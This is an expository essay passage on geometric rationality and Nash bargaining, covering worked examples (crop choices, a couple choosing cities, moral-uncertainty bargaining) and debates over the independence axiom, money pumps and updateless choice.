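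We could move the zero down to the worst possible outcome, assuming there is one. Suppose the worst outcome is a hundred times as far below an empty world as our world is above it. With the worst outcome at 0, the empty world is at 100, our world at 101 and a world twice as good at 102. A gamble with a 51% chance of doubling and a 49% chance of extinction now has a geometric expectation of about 101.015, which is more than 101, so a geometric maximizer accepts it. The example that made the proposal attractive depended on treating extinction as the worst possible outcome.

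Replacing each value v with e^v would also remove the negative values. An empty world would count as 1, and anything worse would fall between 0 and 1. But the geometric expectation of e^v is e^(E[v]), so maximizing it is the same as maximizing ordinary expected goodness.

Even when the zero is clear, we still have to decide whose lives to include. Harwood imagines the last two million people in two fleets of a million each, many light years apart and out of contact. Debris puts half of one fleet at risk. Its captain can save 40,000 of those people for certain, or take a 10% chance of saving all 500,000. If the other fleet is lost, the sure rescue has the higher geometric expectation of survivors, 540,000 against about 536,000. If the other fleet is intact, the gamble has the higher expectation, about 1,544,000 against 1,540,000, so the captain's best choice depends on people he cannot affect.

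Harwood admits that this seems absurd, but offers a partial defence. A conservationist might reasonably take more risks with a colony of rare parrots after learning of another colony, and humanity might be more careful if it knew it was alone in the universe. These examples partly support the captain's choice if what matters is that someone survives. They are less persuasive if each person's life matters for its own sake, because the people on the damaged ships have just as much to lose whether or not the other fleet exists. A limit on total goodness has a similar problem, because it also makes the value of an extra life depend on how many others there are.

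### Does the name mislead?

A commenter on Garrabrant's series prefers existing names, such as "proportional fairness" or "Nash bargaining", or "geometric maximization" for the whole family. He worries that "geometric rationality" sounds like a rival to VNM rationality and encourages people to reject its axioms. He also thinks a fair procedure for a couple is a mechanism for making decisions together, and that we shouldn't call its results the couple's preferences.

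Those who prefer the multiplicative form say the logarithm hides the reasons for a choice. In a weighted product, each factor is one party's gain and each exponent is that party's weight, so it's easy to see why nobody can end up with nothing. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* adds that, unless bargaining underlies the choice, it's hard to explain why anyone would want to maximize the logarithm of what she values.

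That is a good reason for writing the product, but the critic could write it too and still object to the word "rationality". Garrabrant's most precise definition, adopted for the purposes of one post, partly addresses this objection. Under it, preferences are geometrically rational if they maximize a geometric average, over one or more utility functions, of the expected value of each. Someone with a single utility function therefore qualifies just by maximizing its ordinary expectation, so geometric rationality includes VNM rationality as a special case and the two aren't rivals. But a bettor who stakes all her money on the 60% coin to maximize her expected wealth also counts as geometrically rational, which few readers would guess from the name.

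## Which uncertainties should be averaged geometrically, and which arithmetically?

Under that definition, a great deal depends on which interests we combine into a single utility function and which we keep separate. Garrabrant calls the dividing line the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means. The agent averages arithmetically within each cluster, then averages the results geometrically across clusters:

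G across clusters (E within each cluster (quantity))

The clusters are people in Nash bargaining and hypotheses in Thompson sampling. Garrabrant says the parts of a cluster may "exploit" each other, meaning that the agent maximizes their total even if some of them get nothing.

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess share a field and have to choose a crop. Each crop gives each person a fixed number of sacks of grain. The three have equal weights and value grain in proportion to the amount, and they can't draw lots or trade afterwards.

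| Crop | Ruth | Sam | Tess | Score as one cluster | Score with Ruth and Sam as a cluster | Score as three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 9 | 0 | 0 | **3.00** | 0 | 0 |
| Barley | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 | **2.31** | 0 |
| Oats | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.59 | **1.59** |

If all three form one cluster, they plant wheat and Ruth takes everything. Putting Tess outside the cluster gets her a sack, but Sam still gets nothing, because Ruth's seven sacks make up for his loss. Sam gets grain only when he is his own cluster.

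If Ruth could give grain away after the harvest, wheat would be the best choice wherever we drew the boundary, because it yields nine sacks and the alternatives yield eight and five. Three separate clusters would take three sacks each. The boundary would still affect how they divide the grain, but not what they plant.

### Clusters that are too large or too small

The agent that never tests the forest path for wolves has made its clusters too large. It puts all its hypotheses into one cluster, so the hypothesis about wolves determines every action. A bettor who stakes everything on heads likewise puts all her possible selves into one cluster.

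Garrabrant warns that clusters can also be too small. The agent might then divide its time among actions in proportion to their utility, and so never really maximize anything. For example, a woman can divide her hours between a job that pays $30 an hour and one that pays $10. If every dollar on offer counts as a separate stakeholder, three quarters of the weight favours the first job. She spends three quarters of her time there and earns an average of $25 an hour instead of $30. All the money is hers either way, so the sharing benefits nobody. The agent that guesses at the suitcase lock forever makes a similar mistake.

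*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explores whether we could remove the boundary between arithmetic and geometric averaging by averaging geometrically at every level. Its smallest agents each count one thing, such as dollars or bananas. Some combinations of these agents work well. If one agent's score is a person's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and another's is 197.2 minus that temperature, the product is highest at 98.6, so together they regulate body temperature. But if ten agents each count a different good, and every action yields only one of the goods, they may choose all ten actions with equal probability. The explainer expresses a preference for a simpler theory but leaves open whether one is possible.

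### Saving the world and playing video games

Garrabrant illustrates the boundary with a person who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third devoted to playing video games. At first the world-saving part claims all his time because it is the majority. The two parts then bargain, and he spends two thirds of his time on saving the world and one third on games. Later the world-saving part suggests that he look at how much influence he has, work full-time if it is unusually high, and otherwise play.

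To model this, Garrabrant imagines five types of world, which we can treat as equally likely. In world i, an hour of work is i times as likely to save the world as an hour in world 1. Let pᵢ be the share of his time that he spends working in world i. If each part has a single utility function covering all five worlds, bargaining maximizes

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3)

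The best plan is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in the other three. He then saves more worlds and plays more than if he worked two thirds of the time in every world.

Garrabrant thinks this gets the gaming part wrong. The desire to save the world may extend to every possible world equally, but the desire to play is about this one. If he could ask the gaming part before knowing which world he was in, it would choose less play spread evenly over more play concentrated in a few worlds. So Garrabrant splits it into five parts, each with a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1 − pᵢ. Bargaining now maximizes

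(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(10/15) × [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)]^(1/15)

Multiplying each factor 1 − pᵢ by 10i doesn't change the best plan, and it makes the objective the geometric mean of 15 numbers: ten copies of the world-saving sum and the five rescaled factors. These numbers always add up to 150, so their arithmetic mean is 10 and their geometric mean can't exceed 10. The geometric mean reaches 10 when all 15 numbers are equal, which requires pᵢ = (i − 1)/i.

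| | Same split everywhere | One gaming part | Five gaming parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in world 1 | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Work in world 2 | 67% | 0% | 50% |
| Work in world 3 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Work in world 4 | 67% | 100% | 75% |
| Work in world 5 | 67% | 100% | 80% |
| World-saving total | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Gaming total | 1.67 | 2 | 2.28 |

It is as if the gaming parts had equal budgets and an hour in world 5 cost five times as much as an hour in world 1. Each part could buy all the hours in world 1, half the hours in world 2, or a fifth of the hours in world 5.

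Garrabrant says that nobody is exploited under the last plan. Even in world 1, where he never works, the world-saving part is satisfied because he works more elsewhere. But that part gains nothing overall from the trade, since its total is the same as with a fixed split. The gaming parts in worlds 4 and 5 get less than the third of his time they would have if each world bargained separately. Garrabrant calls this the most updateless version of the bargain, meaning that the person keeps to a plan he would have made before learning which world he was in. He allows that one could argue for playing even more, because the parts in other worlds aren't there to enforce the deal. Given these preferences, he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less.

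The same calculation applies if we replace the five worlds with five years of a life. Someone who wants as much play as possible over her life should work through her three most influential years and take the other two off. If we treat each year's desire to play as a separate stakeholder, she should play a little even in her most influential year. But trading leisure across a life is easier to defend than trading it across possible worlds, because someone who overworks this year can enjoy her free time next year, while a person in world 5 never enjoys the games he would have played in world 1.

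### Candidate rules for the boundary

Two of Garrabrant's readers suggested averaging arithmetically over what is commensurable (has a common currency) and geometrically over what isn't. One of them described this using Kaldor–Hicks improvements, which are changes where the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. The rule suits bargaining between people, whose utilities have no common unit. But it doesn't lead to Kelly betting, since heads-self and tails-self both count dollars, or to Thompson sampling, since every hypothesis predicts rewards on the same scale. The reader who mentioned Kaldor–Hicks found it strange to treat viewpoints within one person as incommensurable. The other thought this was fine, because the viewpoints might be separate and very different ways of making sense of the world. That may be true of rival scientific theories, but it's hard to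 believe of two hypotheses that differ only on whether a forest has wolves.

For anything that compounds, the distinction between shared and independent risk gives a clearer answer. A lineage's size is the sum of its survivors across places, and these totals multiply over time, so we don't have to judge where one cluster ends and the next begins. But this rule doesn't apply when Ruth, Sam and Tess choose a crop for one harvest, because their problem isn't about growth. It also doesn't justify Kelly betting for someone who will only make one bet.

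Another rule is to form a cluster wherever the parts are willing to make sacrifices for each other. This is how Garrabrant treats the video-game player, whose world-saving part will give up one world for another while his gaming parts won't. The rule works well when the parts share a goal, but then we hardly need a boundary. Suppose Ruth and Sam each care about the other's grain as much as their own. Each then has a utility of 9 for wheat, 7 for barley and 4 for oats. Three separate clusters choose barley, and the choice is the same if we put Ruth and Sam together, because two factors with the same value multiply to the same result as one factor with their combined weight.

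The rule also rewards parts for refusing to trade. When the gaming part refuses to trade one world for another, its total rises from 2 to 2.28, and the world-saving part's total falls from 12 to 10. Reluctance to trade also doesn't prove that there are separate parts. If the tenth hour of a game is less fun than the first, a single gaming part would also prefer to spread its hours out. It isn't clear what it would mean for possible selves or hypotheses to be willing to trade.

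Garrabrant thinks the boundary depends on context. He endorses his subagents exploiting each other in some places but not in others, and he takes the same view of his family, his country and his species. He says he is only trying to provide a language for discussing the question. People talk about expanding their circle of moral concern, and he suggests that we can also talk about expanding a "circle of exploitation". Perhaps we will eventually want a large one, but we might still keep it small while we are exploring and learning. One of the readers who suggested commensurability thinks the right aim may be to make the clusters as large as possible.

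Leaving the boundary to context makes the theory very permissive. Every crop in the first table is best under some boundary, so we can't predict what the farmers will plant just from knowing they are geometrically rational. We can only rule out a crop if another is better for every farmer.

### Coalitions within coalitions

Groups can bargain with other groups, and Garrabrant would like the result not to depend on how we group people. This works if all the disagreement points are zero. Suppose a woman has weight w within her coalition, and the coalition has weight W. Her utility is raised to the power w in the coalition's score, and that score is raised to the power W in the overall product, so her final exponent is wW. A geometric average of geometric averages is therefore a single geometric average over everyone, as long as the weights multiply. If a group of three and a group of two have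 equal weight, and each group weights its members equally, each person in the group of three has a weight of 1/6 and each person in the group of two has a weight of 1/4. To give all five people the same weight, the groups need weights of 3/5 and 2/5.

The result changes when coalitions have disagreement points of their own, as *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* shows. Let S₁ and S₂ be the scores of two equally weighted coalitions, each a geometric average of its members' gains over going it alone. If the coalitions don't make a deal, their members can still cooperate among themselves, which gives the coalitions scores of D₁ and D₂. Nash bargaining between the coalitions then maximizes

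(S₁ − D₁)(S₂ − D₂) = S₁S₂ − D₂S₁ − D₁S₂ + D₁D₂

The first term is what everyone would maximize in a single large negotiation. The last is a constant, so it doesn't affect the choice. The two cross terms disappear only if D₁ and D₂ are both zero, which requires each coalition to have at least one member who gains nothing from belonging to it.

For example, suppose four people can produce 12 sacks of grain together. The first two could produce 4 sacks without the others, but the second two couldn't produce anything without the first two. Nobody can produce anything alone, so in a single negotiation everyone's disagreement point is zero and each person gets 3 sacks. If the people bargain as two pairs, D₁ is 2 and D₂ is 0, so they maximize (S₁ − 2)S₂. The members of the first pair then get 4 sacks each, and the others get 2 each.

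In this symmetric case, we could get the same division from a single negotiation by setting each person's zero at what she would get within her pair. In general the two methods differ, because subtracting from a coalition's score isn't the same as subtracting from each member's utility. The two friends betting on a coin could combine without these complications because having no money was the zero for each of them and for the pair.

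The explainer's author expects people to form coalitions anyway, since negotiating with everyone at once takes a lot of effort. Geometric averaging therefore doesn't end gerrymandering, because the outcome can still depend on who joins which coalition.

### Bargaining between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right also has to decide which uncertainties to average arithmetically and which geometrically. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as bargainers and use the weighted Nash solution, with the person's credence in each theory as its weight. For each theory, she averages arithmetically over what might happen in the world. She then subtracts a disagreement point from each result and averages geometrically across the theories.

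The most popular alternative is maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory recommends it. MEC averages this arithmetically over theories as well as events, so it needs an exchange rate between theories, and critics doubt that there is one. Bargaining avoids this problem, but it needs a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the theories fail to agree, and there is no fact about what that outcome would be.

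Bargaining is also more cautious than MEC. Like the couple choosing between X and Y, a woman with equal credence in two theories may prefer a coin toss to an option that is sure to favour one of them. The toss has no advantage under MEC.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this kind of caution is less attractive than it looks. Their example is James, who is dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare because he doesn't know which matters more. Suppose he has 60% credence in a theory that favours poverty and 40% in one that favours animal welfare, and each theory values donations in proportion to their size. Under MEC, he should give everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Under bargaining, the best option can be to split the money 60 to 40, which many people would prefer. But a lottery with a 60% chance of giving the whole budget to poverty and a 40% chance of giving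 it all to animal welfare gets the same score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

James could rule out the lottery by averaging geometrically over its outcomes too. Each cause would have some chance of getting nothing, so the lottery would score zero. But he would then override each theory's own judgement about risk.

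Their other main objection is the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and commonsense morality. She has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and spending it on preventing human extinction.

| Combined choice | Utilitarianism | Commonsense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
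| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she treats the two choices separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives both theories an expected score of zero. If she treats them as one choice, with −10 as the disagreement point for each theory, she lets two die and spends the money on preventing extinction, and both theories score 9. Like the video-game player, she finds a better compromise by bargaining over more choices at once. But nobody can plan every choice of a lifetime in advance, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider any narrower framing arbitrary. MEC gives the same answer either way, as long as the two issues are separable under both theories.

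These objections led Greaves and Cotton-Barratt to conclude tentatively in 2019 that at least one version of MEC is better than bargaining. That version rescales theories' scores to have the same spread so that the theories can be compared. In the published version of the paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

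Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend bargaining in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They answer the problem of small worlds by saying that a person should consider all the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as one choice. This is less arbitrary than simply picking a frame, but it makes the right action depend on how far ahead a person can plan. Someone who could only think about one of Jenny's choices at a time might still have to toss the coins.

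Kaczmarek and colleagues also propose a different disagreement point, in which each theory controls a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it. The theories make a deal only if both do better than they would without one. In one example, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she gave half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects would cancel. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so under bargaining she would spend everything on those.

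It's harder to give each theory a share when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory on which he should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% credence in a theory that forbids it. Under a proportional lottery, he would push the man with probability 10%. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They suggest that he could instead do whatever the lottery is most likely to select. He then wouldn't push the man, but his choice would depend entirely on the 90% theory, and proportional representation is supposed to replace that kind of majority rule.

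Bargaining's main attraction is that it resists fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence dominates because it assigns enormous stakes. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a billion doesn't change the Nash solution. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this protection is incomplete. Suppose a person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and the theories prefer different options, each by one unit. If the disagreement point is 1,000 units below the first theory's worse option but level with the second theory's worse option, the Nash solution is the second theory's preferred option.

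The protection also depends on what counts as moral uncertainty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are sentient, and that if they are, a dollar spent on them does a billion times as much good as a dollar spent on people. A dollar spent on insects then does a thousand times as much good in expectation. If Heiyau treats sentience as part of the moral disagreement, with each side's worst option as its zero, bargaining gives insects a millionth of her money. But whether insects feel anything looks like a question of fact. If she treats it as one, it falls inside the cluster, where she averages arithmetically, and all her money goes to insects.

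## Can it be rational to prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes?

A bargainer may prefer tossing a coin to choosing either outcome, which no expected-utility maximizer would do. Garrabrant accepts this conflict with expected utility theory and gives up the independence axiom. His main example is a married couple deciding where to live.

### A couple and three cities

Stated formally, Garrabrant's definition uses a set of utility functions U and a probability distribution P that gives each one a weight. Preferences are geometrically rational if there is some P such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

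M is at least as good as L exactly when G over U (E[U] under M) ≥ G over U (E[U] under L)

The inner average is over outcomes, and the outer one is over utility functions.

In the example, Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob might also get a job in California, which he would like far more, and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant doesn't give any utilities, but these fit his story:

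| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If Alice and Bob have equal weights, the geometric expectation is the square root of the product of their utilities, so we can rank options by the product alone. Without California, the product is 3 for Boston and 2 for Atlanta. A lottery that picks Atlanta with probability q and Boston otherwise gives Alice an expected utility of 1 + q and Bob 3 − 2q. The product (1 + q)(3 − 2q) is largest at q = ¼, where it is 3.125. The couple therefore prefer a lottery with a one-in-four chance of Atlanta to the certainty of either city.

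This violates independence. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, so they should still prefer the Boston option after we mix a ¾ chance of Boston into both. Mixing it into Boston gives Boston for certain, and mixing it into Atlanta gives the lottery, but they prefer the lottery.

Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job, in which case they will go to California. They also need a plan for the other 20%.

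| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 1.2 | 8.2 | 9.84 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 1.0 | 8.6 | 8.60 |

Atlanta is now the better fallback, although both plans include the same 80% chance of California and the couple would choose Boston if California weren't an option. Bob expects so much from California that losing a little in the remaining cases is a small proportional loss for him, while Alice gains 20%. If they have to name a single fallback city, they switch from Boston to Atlanta once the chance of California exceeds one in nine.

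### Earlier arguments for randomizing

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to the economist John Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism. In the version discussed by Bradley and Stefánsson in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, an impartial person has one indivisible good to give to Robbie or Bobbie, who have equal claims to it. She doesn't mind who gets it, but many people think she should toss a coin. Harsanyi's theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply picking Robbie. If getting the good is worth 1 and not getting it is worth 0, the product of the two people's expected utilities is 0 if she picks either of them, and ½ × ½ = ¼ if she tosses a fair coin.

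*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, reached a similar conclusion about AIs. One AI's only goal is for at least 60% of the accessible universe to be turned into paperclips, and another's is the same for staples. They could avoid a destructive war by handing their assets to a new AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. But suppose the new AI would have a 90% chance of success with paperclips and an 88% chance with staples. With equal weights, it would always make paperclips, so the staple maker wouldn't agree to the merger. A coin toss would give the paperclip maker a 45% chance of success and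 the staple maker a 44% chance, which both might accept. But the new AI would have to prefer the toss to both making paperclips and making staples, and no expected-utility maximizer does.

One reply is that the two AIs could toss a coin they both trust, then build a successor that pursues the winner's goal. This works if the loser can't back out. The successor would satisfy the VNM axioms, so only the agreement has to be random.

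Dai also describes a merger that fails because the two AIs have different beliefs. They find a safe whose contents are worth 3 units of utility to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which they could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 units from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 units from trying one, and leave the safe shut. Dai concludes that standard decision theory suits individuals, while an AI that represents a group may need a broader notion of rationality.

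### Can someone exploit the couple?

Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that violating independence is irrational because it can lead people to pay for something they could have kept for free, even when they know in advance what offers they will get. His argument applies directly to Alice and Bob.

Suppose they plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. A broker says that in that case he will let them switch to Boston at no charge. He also offers to cancel this option now, for a fee that lowers each one's utility by 0.1 whatever happens. The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, so they expect to switch. If they keep the option, their fallback is effectively Boston, which gives a product of 8.6. If they pay to cancel it, Alice's expected utility is 1.1 and Bob's is 8.1, for a product of 8.91, so they pay. But they could have had 9.84 without the fee by keeping the option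 and not using it.

In Garrabrant's version, the exploiter waits until the job has fallen through, then offers to let the couple switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse. Bob does very well in the worlds where he is in California, so he can accept a loss in this one. Like the video-game player, the couple choose updatelessly, keeping to the plan that looked best beforehand. If they know they will act this way, they have no reason to pay the broker either.

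Philosophers had already developed a similar idea, called resolute choice. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay, explains it using a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if she always carries out her plans and her choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. But if she lets her choices depend on what might have happened, she can carry out her plans and still violate independence. Machina likewise argued, as *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports, that the charge of exploitability assumes a version of the principle that people who violate independence reject.

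In a December 2022 comment, Garrabrant went further and called expected utility maximization a mistake. Every argument for it that he knows of assumes that when you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else.

### What does "prefer" mean after the bad news?

If the job falls through, the couple would refuse to switch from Atlanta to Boston even for free, although they supposedly prefer Boston. One of Garrabrant's readers asked what "prefer" could mean here. Garrabrant replied that Atlanta alone would be unfair to Bob, but a chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback is fair to him. The preferences are therefore between whole policies. The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta if California was never possible, but we can't infer from this what they will do after losing a chance of it.

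Elliott Thornley, in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, summarizes Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute choice. If the couple still want to move to Boston, they are acting against their preferences. If they now want to move to Atlanta, their preferences have changed, which doesn't defend their original ones.

Garrabrant can answer that they never had a preference about the rest of the plan on its own. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports this kind of answer by arguing that an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects may themselves be part of what she is trying to achieve. If so, we can't conclude that she is irrational just because her later choices look bad when we consider only the outcomes still available.

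This shows that the couple can be consistent, but not that their preferences are right. In Atlanta, Bob gets 1 when he could have had 3, and his compensation is a life in California that he will never have. His sacrifice is easier to accept if he and Alice agreed on the plan in advance, because then he is keeping a promise. But Garrabrant also applies his reasoning to a couple who never discussed a fallback. They accept the job, the funding disappears overnight, and they move to Atlanta because that is what they would have planned. Nobody made a promise in this case, so the argument depends entirely on whether a merely possible life should count against an actual one, a question that also arose for the bettor's possible selves.

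### Can fairness make everyone's prospects worse?

*Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson, 2022) raises a similar problem that doesn't involve an exploiter. Ex-ante prioritarianism gives extra weight to people whose expected well-being is low. It transforms each person's expected well-being with an increasing function that flattens as it rises, then adds the results. With equal weights, using the logarithm as this function gives the same ranking as Garrabrant's rule. Gustafsson's argument applies to any such function.

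Suppose a fair coin picks either Alice or Bob as the winner. Once they know the result, they can either have 10 units each, or give the winner 15 and the loser 6. The equal split has a product of 100 and the unequal one has a product of 90, so they choose 10 each whoever wins. But if they always chose the unequal split, each would expect (15 + 6)/2 = 10.5 before the toss. Treating each result as a separate choice therefore lowers what each of them can expect from 10.5 to 10.

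We could try to avoid this by averaging geometrically over what people end up with instead of what they expect. That restores independence, but can make someone's prospects worse even when there is only one person and one choice. Suppose we are choosing for Alice alone between a certain 10 and an even chance of 15 or 6. The geometric expectation of the gamble is √90, or about 9.49, so we would choose the certain 10 although Alice expects more from the gamble. Gustafsson concludes that prioritarians face much the same problem either way.

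Updateless choice solves the problem with the two splits. Before the toss, always choosing the unequal split gives a product of 10.5² = 110.25, so the couple adopt that plan and stick to it. But after the toss, they still reject an equal split even though they know who will get 15 and who will get 6. Gustafsson objects that this abandons the idea behind prioritarianism, which is that helping people matters more the worse off they are. Garrabrant has a better answer than a prioritarian, because his couple want a fair division of expected satisfaction, which the toss gave them. But he then has to explain when they should measure their expectations.

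### How far back should they look?

Suppose Alice had a 50% chance last year of a job that would have given her 10 and Bob 1, and that Bob's chance at California came up only because she didn't get it. If the couple measure their expectations from last week, they choose Atlanta as the fallback. If they measure from last year, Alice's lost chance counts too:

| Fallback | Alice expected last year | Bob expected last year | Product |
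|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5.6 | 4.6 | 25.76 |
| Boston | 5.5 | 4.8 | 26.40 |

Boston is now the better fallback. The couple can resist exploitation from either starting point as long as they keep it fixed, so the money-pump argument doesn't help them choose between the two.

Gustafsson considers several starting points. The beginning of the decision problem is arbitrary, because we could describe the problem as starting earlier. We could instead start from the first choice each person ever faced. But suppose Alice makes the decision if the coin lands heads, Bob makes it if the coin lands tails, and neither has ever faced a choice before. Both then measure from after the toss and choose 10 each, which again makes both their prospects worse. The beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point, but some of us might never have existed, and it isn't clear that a person who might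 never exist has an expected level of well-being.

### Why not toss the coin again?

If the couple decide their move by a random draw and the result is Boston, they face the same problem on a smaller scale. Boston for certain has a product of 3, and another draw has a product of 3.125. If they ignore the first draw, they will want a second, and then a third, so they may never move.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer this for a fair coin toss. If the person in charge tosses again after heads, the person who won with heads had only a ¼ chance overall, and the other had ¾. Similarly, if the couple draw again only when the result is Boston, Atlanta's overall chance rises from ¼ to 7/16 and the product falls to about 3.05, so a second draw looks worse from the start.

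This answer applies only if they would draw again after one result but not the other. If they decided in advance to ignore the first draw whatever it was, neither the overall chances nor the product would change, so the extra draw would be pointless but not unfair. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another possible explanation, that whoever wins the toss owns the good and the loser no longer has a claim to it. This also rules out a second toss that gave both people an equal chance.

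Bradley and Stefánsson also think that having a chance can benefit someone even if they lose. If the person in charge doesn't stick to the result, she takes that benefit away. On their view, the couple can respect the draw without caring about how life would have gone in another world, because having had a fair chance is a fact about the actual world.

In experiments, people often do try to even things out again. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, describe two households that share 20 lottery tickets, one of which will win a prize. The first household already has the ten red tickets, which it did nothing to earn, and the participant divides the ten blue ones. Most people give all the blue tickets to the second household, so that each has a 50% chance. But if they then learn that the winning ticket is blue, most people divide the blue tickets equally, which makes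 the first household's overall chance 75%.

Geometric maximization with updateless choice recommends leaving the blue tickets where they are, because ½ × ½ is greater than ¾ × ¼. Andreoni and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that participants changed their minds without expecting to. When asked for complete plans in advance, many people gave all the blue tickets to the second household but asked for an equal division if a blue ticket won. The people most likely to switch were also especially likely to want to keep that option. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for the simple rule of treating people equally whenever you have to decide.

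This doesn't show what people ought to do. But Garrabrant's example appeals to our sense of fairness, and these participants' sense of fairness supports only half of his position. They try to equalize chances, but don't treat the chances people have already had as determining what is fair now.

### Can we describe the outcomes more finely?

Another response is that Alice and Bob don't really violate independence. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, notes that apparent violations of expected utility theory disappear if we describe the outcomes differently. If Machina's mother cares about fairness, then "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because I picked her". The mother can give the first a higher utility without violating any axiom.

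One of Garrabrant's critics applies this to the couple by giving them separate utilities for each city with and without a job offer. They can then prefer Atlanta when there is no offer and still satisfy independence. But this reproduces their choice only for some chances of an offer. If Atlanta has the higher utility without an offer, they should choose it whenever they don't get one, even if the chance of an offer was only 5%. Under Garrabrant's rule, they would choose Boston in that case, because 5% is less than one in nine. To match his rule at every probability, we would have to include the earlier chance in the outcome, as in "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California".

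The critic thinks preferences shouldn't depend on probabilities in this way, because people care about events in the world. But Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it can be rational to care about chances themselves. If a 50% chance of getting the good is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain, dividing the chances equally produces more value. They don't think we have to decide whether to describe this as a finer set of outcomes or as a violation of the axiom.

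Finer descriptions also make the axiom less useful. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that if we can add any detail to the outcomes, no behaviour could violate independence, so the axiom can't show that anyone is irrational. The axiom also becomes harder to state. An outcome like "Boston after a one-in-four chance of Atlanta" can't be certain, and mixing it into another lottery would change the chance mentioned in its description. Redescribing the outcomes lets the couple keep their preference for the lottery, so it is a weak objection to Garrabrant unless we limit which details can count.

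### What if Bob can pay Alice?

Moving to Atlanta might also be wasteful. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one, perhaps by paying her. If the job falls through, they could move to Boston, where Bob would give her 1.5 of his 3 units. Alice would have 2.5 and Bob 1.5, which is better for both than the 2 and 1 they would get in Atlanta.

Garrabrant agrees that if the couple can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximize the total at that rate and compensate each other. He chose the example of deciding where to live for the rest of their lives because that decision is big enough that compensation might not be possible.

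The geometric rule leads to the same conclusion when payments are possible. With free transfers, the best division of any expected total T gives each person T/2, so the product is T²/4. This increases with T, so the couple rank policies by their expected total. That is an ordinary expected utility, so they satisfy independence and have no reason to prefer a lottery. Boston with a payment of 1 unit from Bob gives each of them 2, for a product of 4, compared with 3.125 for the lottery.

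*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates the difference with a pile of 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a penny, and Bob can exchange each one for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash solution gives them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and they each end up with $500 million. According to the essay, when people have enough of a resource they all value linearly, Nash bargaining always maximizes the total surplus and splits it equally.

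The argument for randomizing is therefore strongest when people can't divide the good or compensate whoever goes without it. Two children who want the same treat may be in this position, but a couple with a shared bank account often won't be.

### Does Harsanyi's theorem settle the question?

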